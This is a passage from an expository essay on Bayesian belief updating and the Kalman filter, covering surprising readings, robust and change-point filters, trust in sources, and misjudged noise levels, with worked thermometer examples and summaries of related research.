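Greaves and Wallace's argument uses the person's own prior to calculate which plan has the highest expected accuracy, so it favors conditionalizing even when that prior is badly mistaken. Suppose a woman is convinced that a room is at 70 degrees, with a variance of 0.25, when it is really at 78. Her thermometer has an error variance of 5 and reads 78. The filter moves her estimate to 70.4. She now expects a squared error of about 0.24, but the actual squared error is about 58.

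She has updated perfectly. A bookmaker who knew the true temperature would win money from her, but one who knew only her probabilities and her plan for updating them could not guarantee a profit. If she had ignored her model and moved her estimate to 76, she would have been much closer to the truth, although her beliefs would have been incoherent.

In *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Briggs and Pettigrew tried to avoid using the prior to evaluate the plan by scoring the two together. As Pettigrew explains, if the plan does not conditionalize the prior, some other pair is more accurate. A counterexample later showed that one claim in their theorem was false, so the argument needs repair. Even if a repaired version succeeds, it only rules out pairs that fit together badly. The woman's prior and plan fit together well, but so do countless other pairs, most of which disagree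 with hers about the room.

Premises 3 and 4 each combine a claim about what the person believes with a claim about what is true. If the person *believes* that the model is linear, that the noise is normal with certain variances, and that the errors are unbiased and independent, then premises 1 and 2 imply that they should update as the filter does. This "should" is a requirement of coherence, which the woman meets. If those beliefs are also *true*, and the starting belief is as accurate as its variance implies, then the filter's P will match the actual average squared error over many cases, so the filter is accurate by a standard that does not depend on the person's opinion. Premise 1 does not help a person find such a model, however.

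Coherence also leaves a choice to a person whose model implies an answer that they cannot believe. They may accept the answer or decide that the model was wrong. For example, few people would accept that a thermometer reading of 178 degrees should leave them as certain as a reading of 78. The coherence argument requires them only to give up either their disbelief or one of the assumptions that led to the answer.

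## Surprising evidence

Suppose the thermometer from the earlier example reads 150 degrees. The person expected 70, with a variance of 20, and assumes the thermometer's errors have a variance of 5. The gain is 0.8, so the estimate rises by 0.8 × 80 = 64 degrees, to 134. The variance falls from 20 to 4, as it would after any reading.

Hardly anyone would draw this conclusion, and it is strange even on the person's own assumptions. The person is now more certain of 134 than they were of 70, although 134 is 14 standard deviations above the original guess and 7 below the reading. If 134 is right, both the guess and the thermometer were wrong by amounts that the model treats as practically impossible.

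### A response without limit and a variance fixed in advance

Because the gain does not depend on the innovation, a surprise twice as large moves the estimate twice as far, with no upper limit. Even after 100 readings, when the gain has fallen to 0.01, a transmission error that produced a reading 10,000 degrees too high would move the estimate by 100 degrees. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, prove more generally that, for the Kalman filter, the difference between the belief after a corrupted reading and the belief after the correct one grows without bound as the corruption grows. They use a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

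The variance of the person's belief changes in the same way whatever the readings are, so no observation can make the person less sure. This is because the filter multiplies bell curves, and the sum of their quadratic exponents has the same curvature however far apart their centers are. Two sources therefore produce an equally narrow posterior whether they agree or contradict each other.

Surprising evidence can make someone less certain about a yes-or-no question. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a shop is open, then sees that its lights are off, which is nine times as likely if the shop is closed. The odds that it is open fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so the person is now 50% sure. If "open" counts as 1 and "closed" as 0, the variance of the belief is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the shop is open, and it rises from 0.09 to 0.25. A second clue of the same strength would lower the probability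 to 10% and bring the variance back to 0.09. A person who gradually changes their mind on such a question has to become less certain along the way, whereas under the filter someone can go from an estimate of 70 degrees to 134 and become more certain with each observation.

Whatever the shape of their belief, a person who conditionalizes expects evidence to reduce its variance on average, or at least not to raise it. Usually, some possible observations would raise the variance and others would lower it, but in a linear model with normal noise, every possible observation lowers it by the same amount.

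### A thermometer that sometimes fails

Most people would suspect the thermometer if it read 150. We can represent this suspicion by assuming that 95% of readings have a normally distributed error with a variance of 5, as before, and that the other 5% are faults, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 200 degrees, whatever the true temperature.

If the thermometer is working, the person expects a reading near 70 with a variance of 20 + 5 = 25, or a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A reading of 150 is 16 standard deviations away. A fault could easily produce it, so the person becomes practically certain that one did. A faulty reading contains no information about the temperature, so the belief stays at 70 with a variance of 20.

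A reading of 85 is three standard deviations from what the person expected, and a fault is about 5.6 times as likely as a working thermometer to produce it. But working readings are 19 times as common as faulty ones, so the odds are still 3.4 to 1, or 77%, that the thermometer is working. The right belief is the filter's if the thermometer is working, with a mean of 82 and a variance of 4, and the old one if it isn't, with a mean of 70 and a variance of 20. The exact posterior is a mixture of these two bell curves, with a tall peak at 82 and a low one at 70. Its mean is 70 + 0.77 × 12, or about 79.3. Its variance is the average variance of the two curves, 7.7, plus 0.77 × 0.23 × 12², or about 25.4, for the distance between them. The total is about 33, up from 20, so the person is less sure of the temperature than before looking at the thermometer.

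The table compares the filter with the exact answer for five possible readings. The filter's variance is 4 in every row.

| Reading | Filter's mean | Chance of a fault | Exact mean | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 74 | 0.5% | 74.0 | 4.2 |
| 80 | 78 | 2% | 77.8 | 5.9 |
| 85 | 82 | 23% | 79.3 | 33 |
| 90 | 86 | 91% | 71.5 | 40 |
| 150 | 134 | almost 100% | 70.0 | 20 |

For ordinary readings, the Kalman filter and the exact method hardly differ. As the readings become more surprising, the exact estimate rises and then falls, so a reading of 90 moves the belief less than a reading of 80. No linear rule can do this, so it helps little here that the filter is the best linear rule. The exact variance is highest when the person cannot tell whether the reading is good, and returns to its value before the reading when the reading is clearly worthless.

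Both columns of means come from Bayes' theorem, so the person who ends at 134 and the person who stays at 70 have both conditionalized perfectly. They differ only in whether their model allows for faults. Even if faults made up only one reading in a million instead of one in twenty, the exact mean after a reading of 150 would still be 70.

### A bad reading, a sudden change or a wrong model

The example allowed only one explanation for a strange reading, a fault in the thermometer. But the room might really have heated up, perhaps because of a fire. The person should then give up the old estimate in favor of the reading, which is the opposite of what they should do after a fault. The model might also be wrong. If the thermometer's errors are typically 20 degrees rather than 2, the person should give its readings less weight from now on and become less sure of anything they learned from its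 earlier readings.

The existing estimate can also be wrong when the new measurement is sound. The European Space Agency's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) describes how the agency lost a Mars lander in October 2016. After the parachute opened, the lander rotated faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the guidance software's estimate of its orientation became badly wrong. When the software combined this estimate with later radar measurements, it calculated that the lander was below ground. The software then released the parachute early and fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander was still about 3.7 km up, and hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h. According to the BBC's *Schiaparelli*, investigators believed that the craft could still have landed safely if other checks had been in place. A negative altitude shows that something is wrong,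 but not whether the error is in the radar measurement or the orientation estimate.

Shinohara, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference*, simulate a task in which noisy observations scatter around a hidden average that usually stays fixed. Occasionally the average jumps to a new value between 0 and 100, which is called a *change point*. Just as often, the average stays where it was but a single observation, an *outlier*, comes from that same range. Both events are equally likely to produce any given value, so an observation far from the average is strong evidence that one of them has happened but no evidence about which.

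The same thing can happen with the thermometer. Suppose that at each reading there is a 5% chance of a fault and a 5% chance that the temperature has jumped to a new value anywhere from 0 to 200. After a reading of 150, the two explanations are equally likely. The exact belief gives a 50% probability to a temperature near 70 and 50% to one near 150. Its mean is 110, a temperature that both explanations rule out, and its standard deviation is about 40 degrees.

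### How later readings settle the question

An outlier affects one reading, whereas a jump affects all the readings that follow, so one more reading of ordinary quality can nearly settle which occurred. Suppose the next reading is 149. The person would expect this if the temperature had jumped to about 150, but if the first reading was a fault, it would take another rare event to produce the second. The probability that the temperature is near 150 therefore rises from 50% to 99.8%. If the next reading is 71 instead, that probability falls from 50% to about 0.4%.

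In the version with faults but no jumps, the next reading also changes the probability that the less extreme reading of 85 was faulty. If the next reading is 84, that probability falls from 23% to about 0.5%, and the belief settles at 82.9 with a variance of 2.4. If it is 71, the probability rises to 98%, and the belief returns to 71.0 with a variance of 5.7. An ordinary Kalman filter would end at 77.1 with a variance of 2.2 after the reading of 71, because the reading of 85 had already moved its estimate to 82 with a variance of 4.

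If the next readings are 40, 115 and 62, neither a single fault nor a single jump explains them. A long run of such surprises is evidence that the model's noise levels are wrong. Repeated readings near 150 could also mean that the thermometer is stuck, which more readings from it cannot rule out. The person would need a second thermometer, or a hand on the radiator, to find out.

A learner can wait for a second reading before deciding how to respond to a surprising one. In the procedure that Shinohara and colleagues propose, when a reading produces a larger surprise than is typical for the model, the learner processes it as usual but goes on alert. When the next reading arrives, the procedure compares an ordinary update with one that weakens the old belief. If the next reading is close to the old estimate, the ordinary update usually fits better and the alert ends. If it is close to the surprising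 value, the update that weakens the old belief fits better and the gain rises.

The procedure does not require knowing how often jumps or outliers occur. In simulations, Shinohara and colleagues compared it with a Kalman filter that adjusts its own process noise. No setting they tried made that filter better than the procedure at both following jumps and staying steady after outliers. A Bayesian method given the true frequencies of both events followed jumps better than the procedure but was less steady after outliers.

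### Rejecting or discounting strange readings

Engineers usually start by dividing the squared innovation by its variance S and rejecting the reading if the result is above a threshold. With one measurement, a threshold of 6.6 would reject about 1% of good readings. In the thermometer example S is 25, so this test would reject any reading more than about 13 degrees from 70, including the reading of 85.

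Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, recommend letting operators override the test for each type of measurement, so that they can make the filter accept or reject a reading. The handbook describes the test as unnecessary for a purely linear filter, but that is true only if the noise behaves as the model assumes. The faulty thermometer is linear most of the time, and its user would still benefit from the test.

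Rejecting a reading sets the gain to zero, which leaves the estimate and its variance unchanged. If the reading was right, the next one will be about as far from the estimate, and the filter will reject that too. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (Shankar, Wilms and colleagues, 2025) describes such cascades and proposes doubling the variance after each rejection. Suppose a person estimates the temperature at 70 with a variance of 4, but it has really risen to 85. With no process noise and no doubling, the person would reject readings of 85 forever. With doubling, the variance rises to 8, 16 and 32, and the fourth reading of 85 passes the test. The gain is then 32/37, or about 0.86, and the estimate moves to 83. With a larger multiplier, the filter would recover from a real change sooner, but a short run of bad readings could then pull the estimate so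 far off that the filter would reject the good ones that followed.

Outliers also distort a person's estimate of how noisy an instrument is. In one of Shankar and colleagues' simulations, a tenth of the readings came from a distant cluster. A standard method that treated every reading as valid made errors in estimating the observation noise that were 83 times as large as those of a method given the locations of the bad readings. Their own method, which searches for the bad readings while it fits the model, did almost as well as the method given their locations. It was much less successful with mild outliers, and in long series it detected only about 40% of the smallest ones. On clean data, their outlier-rejecting filter forecast less accurately than an ordinary Kalman filter.

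A gentler approach gives the observation noise thicker tails than a bell curve, so that large errors are rare but plausible. *Variational Robust Kalman Filters* (2025) uses *Student's t distribution*, which amounts to treating each reading's noise variance as unknown and estimating it from how badly the reading fits. With a common setting for the tails (three degrees of freedom) and a scale of R = 5, the filter treats a reading r degrees from the new estimate as if its noise variance were (15 + r²)/4. Because the new estimate and this variance depend on each other, a computer alternates between calculating them until they agree.

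For a reading of 85 degrees, the estimate and the effective noise variance are consistent with each other when the estimate is 80. The reading is then 5 degrees from the estimate, so its effective noise variance is 10. This gives a gain of 20/30, which moves the estimate up from 70 by two thirds of the 15-degree difference. For a reading of 150, the effective variance is about 1,560 and the estimate rises only to 71. These estimates are the most probable temperatures, not the means.

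When a reading conflicts with the prediction, the person's response depends on which of the two they assume has a thick-tailed distribution. If the instrument's noise has the thick tail, a large surprise leads them to discount the reading. If the prediction has it and the instrument's noise is normal, the same surprise leads them to discount the old belief. If neither has it, the filter averages the prediction and the reading in fixed proportions, regardless of the size of the surprise. Other methods explicitly represent whether a reading is an outlier. *Robust Filtering* (2025), for instance, adds a yes-or-no variable for this to each reading, and the estimate ignores those marked yes.

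Duran-Martin and colleagues avoid the repeated calculations. Their update for a single quantity has four steps:

1. Predict the reading and calculate the innovation e, as usual.
2. Calculate a weight w² = 1/(1 + e²/c²), where c is the size of surprise at which the person starts to be suspicious.
3. Replace the observation noise R with R/w², which makes a surprising reading count as a noisier one.
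4. Carry out the ordinary correction step.

With c = 10 degrees, a reading of 85 has an effective noise variance of 16.25 instead of 5, so the gain is 0.55, the estimate rises to 78.3 and its variance falls to 9.0. A reading of 150 has an effective noise variance of 325, so the gain is 0.06, the estimate rises to 74.6 and its variance falls to 18.8. In this example, no reading can move the estimate by more than about 9 degrees. Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that this weight always bounds the influence of a corrupted reading. The method needs about as much computation as an ordinary filter. In their tests, which included tracking objects and training neural networks as data arrived, it matched or beat slower robust methods.

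The weighted update is a compromise as a model of rational belief. Its variance depends on the data but can never rise above its value before the reading, so the method cannot reproduce the increase from 20 to 33. The weight also depends on what the person expected, so the order of the readings matters even when the temperature is constant. With c = 10, readings of 78 and then 90 lead to an estimate of 79.6, while 90 and then 78 lead to 78.3. Someone who conditionalizes on the model with random faults would reach the same belief in either order. The authors call their approach *generalized Bayes* because it replaces the likelihood with a chosen measure of how badly each state fits the data.

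### Allowing for change points

A *change-point model* handles sudden changes in the world by keeping several hypotheses about when the last change occurred. Each hypothesis has its own Kalman filter, which uses only the readings since that time. When a reading arrives, the hypotheses whose filters predicted it well gain probability. A fixed share of the probability, such as 5%, goes to a new hypothesis that a change has just happened, and its filter starts with a vague prior. The person's overall belief is the average of the filters, weighted by the probabilities of their hypotheses.

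In a quiet period, the hypotheses with a long history get the most weight, and the overall gain falls with each reading, as it does for a fixed quantity. After a jump, those hypotheses predict badly, so the weight shifts to the recent ones and the gain rises sharply. An ordinary filter uses the same amount of process noise throughout, which is too high for the quiet period and too low after the jump.

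Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, applies such a method to forecasting electricity consumption a day ahead. The method detected a change on 7 March 2020, when a Covid lockdown began, and its count of the time since the last change then rose steadily as the new pattern held. *A Neural Implementation of the Kalman Filter* describes a simulated brain circuit that works similarly. According to its abstract, the circuit matches the filter when errors are small and responds to change points when they are large.

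A model that allows for jumps but not for outliers can only account for a stray reading as a jump, followed by a jump back at the next reading. Duran-Martin finds this in data with thick-tailed noise, where the version without protection against outliers splits the series into too many periods. The thesis therefore combines the change-point method with the weighted update.

### Beliefs with several peaks

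If each reading may be faulty, the exact belief is a mixture of bell curves, one for each hypothesis about which readings were faulty. The number of curves doubles with each reading and reaches 1,024 after ten. Keeping them all soon becomes impractical, so programs that run several filters at once drop the least probable hypotheses or merge similar ones.

The crudest form of merging replaces the mixture with one bell curve that has the same mean and variance. In the example with jumps, this turns the two peaks at 70 and 150 into a curve centered on 110. Anyone who acts on that center will be wrong whichever explanation is true. But the estimate then moves almost all the way to the next reading, because the merged variance of about 1,600 gives that reading a gain of nearly 1. Merging does more harm when the old estimate was well supported. If 50 readings had reduced the variance to 0.1 and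 the surprise was only a fault, the next good reading would bring the estimate back to about 70, but with a variance of 5, so the precision gained from the 50 readings would be lost. Shinohara and colleagues' well-informed competitor merges its hypotheses in this way, which probably helps to explain why it was unsteady after outliers.

A *particle filter* represents the belief by a set of samples, so it doesn't have to assume the belief has a particular shape. For the thermometer, a computer might draw 1,000 temperatures from the prior. After a reading of 85, it weights each sample by the likelihood of that reading, including the chance of a fault. It then draws 1,000 new samples from the old ones in proportion to their weights. About 770 will belong to the peak near 82 and 230 to the one near 70. To predict, the computer moves each sample according to the law of motion and adds a random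 disturbance.

Reweighting can only shift belief among the samples already in the cloud. Among 1,000 samples from a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a variance of 20, the most extreme will be about 15 degrees from the mean. If the temperature has jumped to 150, reweighting can't move the belief there unless the law of motion regularly sends a few samples far away. States made up of many quantities need enormous clouds, which is why Duran-Martin and colleagues left particle methods out of their comparisons.

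### Curved relationships

Large surprises cause a separate problem when the law of motion or the instrument is nonlinear. The extended Kalman filter predicts with the true nonlinear formulas and uses linear approximations only for the gain and the variance. Each approximation is the tangent to the curve at the current estimate, so it works well if the curve is nearly straight over the range the person considers possible.

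Suppose an instrument measures the square of an object's velocity, with a noise variance of 1. The estimated velocity is 0.5, with a variance of 1, and the instrument reads 25. The true velocity must be close to 5 or −5. At 0.5, the slope of the squared-velocity curve is 1 and the expected reading is 0.25, so the gain is 0.5 and the estimate jumps to 12.9. The variance falls to 0.5, although a velocity of 12.9 would have produced a reading of about 166. If the estimate had been exactly zero, the slope would have been zero and the reading would not have changed the estimate or its variance.

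Carpenter and D'Souza say this is why an extended filter must reject large innovations even when its sensors behave perfectly. They also warn that its variance can become too small, which makes it reject good measurements. If the estimate still looks sound, they suggest keeping it and resetting the variance, a deliberate admission of ignorance that the standard equations do not allow. With such precautions the method has an excellent record. They report that nobody has attributed a failure to an extended filter in dozens of missions of the Gemini and Apollo era and more than a hundred Space Shuttle flights.

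Weather forecasters use the *ensemble Kalman filter*, which can handle very large states. It moves a set of samples through the nonlinear law of motion, but corrects each sample with a Kalman gain estimated from the set. The correction is still proportional to the surprise, so Duran-Martin and colleagues add their weights to this method too.

### Doubting the source

Handling the faulty thermometer required a guess about what might go wrong. In *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) ask more generally how a rational person updates their beliefs when they are told how a source works but do not fully believe it.

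They equate complete trust with a property they call *homogeneity*. Under homogeneity, the posterior does not change if a message becomes a hundred times rarer whatever the truth is. All the message's likelihoods shrink by the same factor, which cancels when Bayes' theorem scales the results to add up to one. The Kalman filter has this property, which explains its response to a reading of 150. The reading was almost impossible at every temperature the person took seriously, but the filter uses only how likely it was at each temperature relative to the others.

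Noor and Yang drop homogeneity and keep the other conditions that characterize Bayesian updating in their framework. One of these, for example, requires a person who would prefer an option under either of two accounts of the source to prefer it when unsure which account is true. They prove that such a person must still use Bayes' theorem, but with the likelihood

τ × (stated likelihood) + (1 − τ) × (alternative likelihood)

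Here τ is the person's trust in the stated account, and the alternative is the person's own theory of where the message might have come from. The thermometer with faults has this form, with τ = 0.95 and an alternative in which readings are spread evenly from 0 to 200. A message that fits the alternative better than the stated account lowers the person's trust in the stated account.

In one example, a person receives a text message, apparently from a sibling, asking for money. Suppose the person starts out 50% confident that the sibling needs help. A sibling who texts often has a 60% chance of sending such a message if in need and a 6% chance if not. For a sibling who rarely texts, the chances are 0.6% and 0.06%. The ratio is ten to one in both cases, so a person who is certain that the sibling sent the message should be 91% confident in both that the sibling needs help. But suppose the person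 allows a 1% chance that a scammer is at work, who would certainly send the message whether or not the sibling needs help. The probability that the sibling needs help is then 90% for the frequent texter but only 60% for the rare one.

This person satisfies an axiom that Noor and Yang call *underreaction to surprises*. Someone who prefers one option to another both before and after a message must still prefer it after the message when that message is rarer. Making a message more surprising can therefore only pull the person back towards their original opinion. Noor and Yang prove that a person with incomplete trust satisfies the axiom exactly when the alternative theory is uninformative, as it is with random faults and indiscriminate scammers. The person's beliefs then always lie between the prior and the belief that complete trust would produce, as the exact means in the thermometer table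 do.

The opposite axiom, *overreaction to surprises*, requires that making a message rarer never moves the person's belief back toward their prior. This needs an alternative theory under which the message is more revealing than the source's own account implies. For example, the person might think there is a 1% chance that the sibling has lost the use of their usual phone app, in which case the sibling would text half the time if in need and never otherwise. A text from the sibling who rarely texts then raises the probability of need to 95%, compared with 91% if the person trusted the sibling's account completely. But Noor and Yang prove that no single alternative theory can produce overreaction for every account a source might give. An uninformative alternative, by contrast, makes a person cautious about every surprise.

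## When the noise levels are unknown or misjudged

An engineer has to supply a Kalman filter with values for the process noise Q and the observation noise R. A person who reasons like the filter must likewise judge how fast the world changes (Q) and how noisy the evidence is (R). The two are easy to confuse because either can explain a surprise. If a shop's takings jump one week, business may have picked up for good, or it may just have been a lucky week. An owner who overestimates Q will tend to read a lucky week as lasting growth and overreact, while one who overestimates R will tend to dismiss real growth as luck and react too slowly.

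Engineers usually cannot compare a filter's estimates with the truth. *Introduction to Estimation*, a set of engineering lecture notes, calls this a problem of introspection, because the only evidence of how well a filter works is the observations it has already used. The notes give a rule of thumb that adjusting a filter takes ten times as long as programming it. Engineers have mostly "tweaked rather than tuned" their filters, as Shyam Mohan M, Naik and colleagues (2015) put it in *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics*.

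They trace the problem back to Indian astronomers, who from about AD 500 revised their planetary tables by adding a fraction of the difference between observed and predicted positions. They think the astronomers must have chosen that fraction by judgment. A 1607 revision, based on thirty years of observations, included a warning that its predictions would eventually go wrong and that people should watch for this.

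### What a wrong noise level costs

In the random walk from earlier, with Q = 1 and R = 2, the best gain is 0.5 and the error variance after each correction is 1. If a woman knows R but thinks Q is 0.01, her gain settles at 0.068, and she believes her error variance is K × R, or 0.14.

Her real errors follow from the true noise levels. After each reading she keeps a share 1 − K of her old error and of the quantity's latest movement, and adds a share K of the instrument's error. Once the error variance V has settled,

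V = (1 − K)²(V + Q) + K²R

With K = 0.068 and the true values of Q and R, V is about 6.7, nearly fifty times what she believes. Her 95% interval contains the true value about 23% of the time. She would do better to use only the latest reading, which has an error variance of 2. If the quantity jumps, she needs about ten readings to absorb half of the jump, while someone with the right gain needs one.

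The table shows this mistake and four others. In each, the person is wrong about Q, R or both by a factor of 100.

| Believed Q | Believed R | Gain | Believed error variance | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2 (correct) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.07 | 13.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 1 |

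The steady gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R, so a person who thinks the world hardly changes and a person who thinks the evidence is very poor end up with the same estimates. But the first is much too confident in them, and the second is not confident enough. In the last row, the two mistakes cancel in the gain, so the person makes the best possible estimates but believes they are a hundred times less precise than they really are.

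Overestimating Q does less harm here than underestimating it, because a person with too high a Q at worst adopts each new reading as their estimate, while a person with too low a Q can fall far behind the true value. If the person's values for Q, R and the starting variance are all at least as large as the true ones, and the rest of the model is right, the actual error variance never exceeds the variance the person believes. Someone who knows only upper limits for the noise can therefore use those limits and avoid overconfidence, though with some loss of accuracy.

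### Divergence and dogmatism

Engineers say a filter *diverges* when its actual errors become very large compared with the variance it calculates. The woman's error variance levels off at 6.7, but if she thought the quantity was fixed, with Q = 0, her gain would keep falling towards zero. After 300 readings she would believe her error variance was 0.007, when it was really about 100 and still rising.

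Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, showed that raising the assumed process noise cures the problem in some cases but not in others. It would work for the woman, but not for a person who models a steadily accelerating quantity as a random walk. Whatever fixed Q that person chooses, the estimate will fall further and further behind. To keep up, the person has to add speed and acceleration to the state.

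The woman looks dogmatic because new evidence hardly moves her and she is far too sure of her estimate. But she does not favor evidence that supports her opinion. A reading 3 above her estimate moves it exactly as far as a reading 3 below. If the quantity stopped changing, she would eventually find its value.

Her certainty that Q is 0.01 is harder to defend. Suppose she had given Q = 1 a chance of one in a million and updated that probability as well. Once her errors have reached their usual size, a typical reading multiplies the odds in favor of Q = 1 by about four, so about ten readings would be enough to change her mind. In a case this simple, divergence lasts only if the person is certain about the noise level or never checks it. Such certainty is dogmatism about the model, even in someone with an open mind about the quantity, while failing to check may just be inattention.

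### Checking the surprises

A person can use the innovations to check the model. If the model is right, the squared innovations should match, on average, the variance S that the person calculates for them. The test in the lecture notes is to divide each squared innovation by S and average the results, which should give about 1. For 100 innovations, this average should lie between 0.74 and 1.30 about 95% of the time. The woman expects her squared innovations to average about 2.1, but they average 9.7, so her test gives 4.5.

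The innovations should also have no pattern. If today's innovation helps to predict tomorrow's, the person has failed to use some of the information in today's reading. With 100 innovations, the correlation between each one and the next should usually be within 0.2 of zero. The woman's is 0.72, because her estimates lag behind the quantity and her innovations keep falling in the same direction. A person who overreacts has a negative correlation. After a reading that is too high by chance, their estimate is too high as well, so the next reading tends to be lower than they expected.

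| Believed Q | Believed R | Average squared innovation divided by S | Correlation between successive innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 2 (correct) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.05 | −0.39 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 4.7 | −0.39 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.01 | 0 |

Neither check is enough alone. The size of the innovations doesn't show whether Q or R is too low, and their pattern looks perfect even when both are a hundred times too high. With both checks, a person can distinguish all six cases. They can use the pattern to decide whether to raise or lower the ratio of Q to R, then use the size to set the scale of both.

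In practice the diagnosis is less certain, because correlated innovations can also come from a faulty law of motion, such as one that leaves out acceleration. According to the lecture notes, innovations sometimes fail to reveal serious modeling errors, and completely separating errors in the process from errors in the observations requires knowing the true state.

### Learning both levels from the readings

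A person can also estimate Q and R directly, without running a filter first. For a random walk, the change from one reading to the next is the quantity's real movement, plus the new instrument error, minus the old one. These three parts are independent, so

variance of the changes = Q + 2R

Each instrument error enters two successive changes, first with a plus sign and then with a minus sign. If a reading is too high by chance, the change leading up to it is too large and the change after it is too small. Real movements leave no such trace, because they last. Hence

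covariance of successive changes = −R

In the example, the changes have a variance of 5 and successive changes have a covariance of −2. The covariance gives R = 2, and subtracting 2R from the variance gives Q = 1. The shop owner can apply the same idea without algebra. If good weeks tend to be followed by a drop of about the same size, most of the variation is luck.

The method in Mehra (1970), *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering*, tests the innovations for correlation to check whether a filter is optimal. If it isn't, the method uses the correlations to estimate Q and R. The estimates approach the true values as observations accumulate, provided the system and its noise levels are constant. Fifty years later, *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering* reported that reliable algorithms were still scarce and that researchers disagreed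 about the exact conditions under which the data determine the noise levels.

Even when they do, precise estimates take a lot of data. With 100 changes, the estimate of Q from the two formulas has a standard error of about 0.7 when Q is 1, so it will sometimes come out negative. The most efficient statistical methods cut the standard error roughly in half. A person who knows R can discover within a dozen readings that Q is 1 rather than 0.01, but would need about 130 readings to favor Q = 1 over Q = 2 by twenty to one. Anyone who checks can therefore find a large mistake easily, though moderate ones can last a long time.

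### Rare breaks and changing noise

Suppose that 100 successive changes include one genuine jump of 50. The jump adds 50²/100 = 25 to the variance of the changes and almost nothing to their covariance, so the estimate of Q rises from about 1 to about 26. This is too large for the ordinary steps and too small for the jump.

A single faulty reading that is 50 too high appears as a rise followed by a fall. It raises the variance by 50 and lowers the covariance by 25, which leaves the estimate of Q unchanged but raises the estimate of R from 2 to 27. *Outlier-robust Autocovariance Least Square Estimation via Iteratively Reweighted Least Square* (2026) addresses this problem. It builds on the standard method, which estimates Q and R by fitting a linear regression to the covariances of the innovations. The robust version repeats the regression with less weight on the data that fit badly.

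Weighting of this kind doesn't show how often jumps occur. If a jump has a 1% chance of occurring at each step, more than a third of people who watch for 100 steps will see none, and they will have little reason to expect any. A person would need to see about 100 jumps, or about 10,000 steps, to estimate their frequency to within 10%. The readings between jumps contain almost no information about the size of the next one.

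The noise levels may also change. Prices may be steady for a decade and then volatile for two years. Estimates of Q based on the older data are then misleading, but there are few recent data to use instead. With only the last 20 changes, the standard error for Q in the example is about 1.6. To decide how far back to look, the person needs some idea of how fast Q itself changes, just as they needed Q to decide how much weight to give older observations when estimating the state.

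### Investors who expect too little change

Qiu (2026), in *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks*, models investors who make this mistake while estimating *factor premia*, the extra returns that certain groups of stocks, such as those of small companies, earn on average. In the model, the true premia drift and occasionally jump. The investors use a Kalman filter that allows for no jumps and has too small a Q, so their gain is too low. Qiu proves that their estimates stay biased for many periods after a jump, and that the bias lasts longer when their assumed Q is smaller.

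All of this follows from the assumptions, including the one that investors never correct their Q. Qiu does not mean this literally, but argues that investors learn about variances and rare jumps much more slowly than about the premium itself. This defense is reasonable for rare jumps but weaker for a Q that is far too small at every step, because even a short run of innovations can expose the error.

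Qiu fitted two statistical models to monthly returns, a stable one that represents investors' beliefs and one that allows breaks. Qiu measured "mislearning" by how much better the second model predicted each month's return than the first. For six standard factors taken together, with controls for risk, high mislearning was associated with higher returns over the next 12 months (p = 0.003), but not over the next three or six. The 12-month relation was not statistically significant without the controls. Adding them also cut the sample roughly in half. Across a wider 212 portfolios, Qiu found no reliable link between mislearning and later returns relative to risk.

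The data do not show that investors use too small a Q, though Qiu's theory shows how doing so would affect them. The data include no reports of what investors believed. Even if every investor used the right Q, the break model might predict better than the stable one in risky periods, and those periods might pay higher returns. The breaks are also hard to see as rare events, because the break model puts 47% of months in a break state for the stock market as a whole. In those months, it predicted slightly worse than the stable model.

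### Beliefs that narrow only when the model predicts well

Some statisticians would rather change how beliefs respond to evidence than look for a better model. Suppose a thermometer hangs in a doorway between two rooms. Half of its readings cluster around 60 degrees and half around 80, but its owner assumes there is one fixed temperature. As readings accumulate, the owner's Bayesian belief converges on 70, a temperature the thermometer hardly ever shows, and its variance shrinks towards zero.

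McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose a belief that would put half of its weight near 60 and half near 80. Both kinds of belief minimize a penalty, which for a single reading z is

Bayesian: average of [−log p(z | x)] + distance from the prior

Predictively oriented: −log [average of p(z | x)] + distance from the prior

Here p(z | x) is the likelihood of the reading if the state is x. The averages run over all states, weighted by the new belief, and the distance measures how far the new belief is from the old one. The Bayesian penalty scores each state's forecast separately and then averages the scores, so with enough data all the weight goes to the best single state. The other penalty averages the forecasts first and then scores the result, so if a mixture of states predicts better than any single state, the belief stays spread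 out no matter how much data arrives.

*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) does the same for unknown curves. When each data point comes from one of two curves at random, the standard Bayesian method fits a single curve between them, while the paper's method recovers both.

Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026), in *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, turn the idea into a filter. The prediction step stays the same. The correction step chooses the bell curve with the smallest predictively oriented penalty, which a computer has to search for. For a single quantity measured directly, the gain is

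K = P⁻/(P⁻ + P′ + R)

where P′ is the new variance. A larger surprise raises P′, which lowers the gain. The table compares this filter with the ordinary one for the earlier thermometer, with a prior mean of 70, a prior variance of 20 and R = 5. Variances are in brackets.

| Reading | Ordinary filter | Predictively oriented filter |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70.0 (4) | 70.0 (7.8) |
| 78 | 76.4 (4) | 73.8 (16.9) |
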